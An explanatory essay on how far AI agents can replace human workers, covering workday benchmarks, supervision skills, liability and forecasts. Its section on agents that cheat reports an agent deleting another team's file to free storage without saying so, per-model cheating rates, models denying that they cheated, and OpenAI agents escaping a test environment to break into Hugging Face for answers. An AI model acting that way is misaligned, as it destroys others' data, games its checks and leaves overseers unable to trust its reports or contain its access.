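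ORGWorld tests AI agents in simulated nine-hour workdays, in which an agent's responsibilities change and it has to follow the organisation's rules. Of the 18 models tested, Claude Fable 5.2 did best, completing 69.6% of the days, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). The next best model completed 55.4%, and 13 of the others completed less than 20%. In an earlier test on freelance projects worth over $140,000 in total, agents failed at 97% of the work, according to UNU's *Beyond the Hype*. The two tests measure different things, so comparing their results doesn't show how much agents have improved.

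### The supervisor who is out of practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge foresaw why such supervision would be difficult. She argued that an operator who takes over only when something goes wrong needs more skill than one who runs the plant by hand, because the process is in an unusual state by then. But automation takes away the practice that maintains this skill. An operator who has only been watching also needs time to work out what the process is doing.

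Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on what they learned by running it manually, but their successors won't have that experience. She therefore thought the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need help, might need the most spending on training. She suggested, among other things, that operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift or practise on a simulator, although a simulator can't reproduce faults nobody has foreseen.

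Software engineers may be in the early stages of this. The Decoder quotes an Anthropic employee who had not written any code for about five months. At OpenAI, several teams held drop-in sessions to help researchers with broken experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. If agents now handle the common problems, the people who ran those sessions will mostly see the difficult ones, and new staff will have fewer easy problems to learn from.

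The danger is smaller in most software than in a chemical plant. An engineer who doesn't understand a faulty change can usually undo it and spend a day reading the code, while a control-room operator may have only minutes to act. The engineer can also ask another agent to explain the code, but that helps only if the engineer still knows enough to notice a wrong explanation.

Even experienced people are imperfect judges of AI output. In OpenAI's GDPval tests, human graders agreed with each other only about 70% of the time on the quality of professional work, according to Justified Posteriors, a podcast on the economics of AI. One expert's approval is therefore weak evidence that the work is good. Developers also tended to overestimate how much AI had raised their productivity, according to METR research cited by The Decoder, so a firm can't rely on its staff's impressions to learn whether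 an agent saves time once the time spent checking its work is counted.

### Agents that cheat

Failures are harder to catch when an agent meets the measure of success without doing the job properly, which researchers call reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Anyone who checked only the amount of free space would have approved the result.

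The test comes from the security start-up Gray Swan, which launched a public record of its results in early December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates below come from Gray Swan and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

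| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | About one run in every |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 125 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 24 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% | 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | 1.6 |

A firm that switched from Grok 4.7 to GPT-6.2 Astra would avoid about 98% of the cheating, if its tasks resembled Gray Swan's. Few reviewers could catch that large a share by reading more carefully. But Bainbridge's vigilance problem returns when cheating is rare, since a reviewer who finds one case in 125 will struggle to stay suspicious while reading the other 124.

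Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable way to check its work. In July the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026) in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

A rare exception can also take far more work to handle than the usual ones. InternetUA reports that a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. Teams then had to rework their methods to fit new restrictions, and the company paused some training for two weeks. In the formula, *p* for such an event is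 tiny, but *E* includes weeks of work by many people.

### Where agents differ from appliances

Unlike a dishwasher, which can't collect plates from the table, an AI agent can fetch much of its own input. An agent asked to fix a hotel's website, for example, can search the hotel's files, open the site and reproduce the fault before anyone has fully explained it.

Agents can also use software built for people. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task. An earlier model scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Home robots, by contrast, still fail at almost half of their chores in unfamiliar homes.

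Existing software that is awkward to use is usually cheap to change. Dishcraft had to make new plates for its robot, and a shop that uses radio tags has to buy one for every garment, but a company that builds a direct connection between its booking system and its agents pays for it once. The hotel's engineer can also write down the accountant's rule about dates, so that every later agent can read it. People then do occasional maintenance instead of repeated loading, as they do when a robot vacuum has a self-emptying dock.

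Improvements also spread faster with AI than with household appliances. A household keeps its dishwasher for perhaps ten years, however good the new ones are, while the supplier of an AI model can upgrade millions of users at once. A new fault also reaches all of them at once. General-purpose AI models are close to the shared systems that, in the partial-automation model, made nearly all visual work worth automating.

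These differences make the household machines a poor guide to how quickly agents will improve. People have loaded dishwashers by hand for over a century, while OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months.

### Goals, permission and liability

Agents still need someone to decide what they should do. OpenAI said in September that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. When it sorted its agents' output into six kinds of research work, high-level planning made up a minimal part. This is weak evidence about who plans, because stating a decision takes fewer words than writing a program. The State of AI reports that Anthropic also names choosing goals as a substantial weakness of Claude.

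AI agents may be getting better at deciding what to do next. At points in research sessions where a person had chosen the next step, Anthropic's best model made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news. OpenAI's researchers said people came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would remain better than AI at coming up with ideas.

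AI can become better than people at choosing the best experiment, because that is a skill, but what the hotel's owner wants depends on the owner. A very capable agent could guess most of it from old emails and ask about the rest, so it would need only a sentence or two of briefing. But the owner would still have to want something, just as a perfect kitchen robot would still need to know whether the family wants its good glasses washed by hand.

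An AI's permission to act is separate from its ability. The Rundown AI reports that at Anthropic, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. In Baum and Laux's terms, the engineer was a gate. Anthropic could stop requiring the engineer's approval without improving the AI, or keep requiring it after the engineer had stopped finding mistakes.

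Liability gives firms a reason to keep people on work that AI could do more cheaply. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay model a firm that gives each task to whichever worker, human or AI, has the lower cost after allowing for risk. Human risks include errors, absence and turnover, while the AI's include unreliability, breaches of regulations and damage to reputation. Suppose a person does a task for $50 with $5 of expected losses, and an AI does it for $10. The firm should choose the AI if the AI's expected losses are below $45, which is probably true for advertising copy but may not be for a tax return that could bring a large fine.

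In this model, a single task normally goes entirely to either a person or an AI. Firms still use both, because risks differ between tasks or because a rule, such as Utah's medical review requirement, sets a minimum share of human work. The model takes the size of the risks as given, so it cannot be used to predict how quickly they will fall.

Better agents should need less briefing and less help when they get stuck. They may also make fewer hidden mistakes, though a firm must still check some of their work to know that. Even if agents overcome all of these weaknesses, people could still be needed to authorize their actions and be liable for the results.

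### Physical work as the last bottleneck

AI agents that needed no other help could still depend on people for manual work. In Restrepo's model of an economy where AI can do any task given enough computing power, labour's share of income falls towards zero as computing power grows. Labour's share also falls towards zero under full automation in Growiec's model.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) instead assumes that physical tasks take far more computing to automate than mental ones, and that some may be impossible to automate. If production requires both kinds of task, people's physical work becomes the bottleneck and gains value, as the remaining work does under Growiec's partial automation.

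In Bara's numerical example, the two kinds of work contribute equally to output, and replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of mental work. Computing grows by about 22% a year:

| Years from the start | What machines can do | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Neither | 100% |
| 11.5 | Mental work | 50% |
| 92 | Both | 0% |

If some essential physical work could never be automated, workers would continue to receive half of all income. The economy would keep growing, but only about half as fast as computing if the number of workers and their productivity stayed the same.

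The dates depend heavily on the assumptions. Computing growth of 22% a year is slow by recent standards. If computing doubled every year, machines would take over mental work after 3.3 years and physical work after 27. The permanent 50% follows from assuming that some physical work can never be automated, which Bara does not show.

The dishwasher shows another weakness in the argument. Its water jets need almost no computing, so how much computing a physical task requires depends on how people design the task, and agents may become good at redesigning it. But in more than a century, engineers have not found an equally simple way to load the racks. Bara's argument is more convincing as a reason to expect that automating some physical work will take a long time than as a reason to expect that people will always do it.

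### Slow organisations or fast researchers

Two forecasts from November 2026 contradict each other on how long people will be needed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on the technology's abilities. They expect those abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the idea that AI will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with a verifiable answer and on open-ended ones.

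Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would also have put superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was the speed of progress in mathematics.

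Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, describes an even faster possibility in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). If the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic compounds, an extrapolation that Cotra calls naive implies superintelligence within a year.

The disagreement is partly about whether success on checkable tasks will carry over to other tasks. AI has an advantage in mathematics because a program can check a formal proof, so an agent can learn from millions of attempts without a person judging each one. Epoch's tasks can't be checked this way, and no model has yet met Epoch's standard for an employee. METR's measure can't resolve the disagreement because it covers clearly defined tasks, where Kapoor and colleagues also think AI does best.

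Both forecasts could also be partly right. By 2028, a laboratory might have agents as good as its best researchers. The hotel might still have an engineer approve each change to its website, because nobody has revised the hotel's insurance policy or decided who would be accountable to a guest who arrived on the wrong day.
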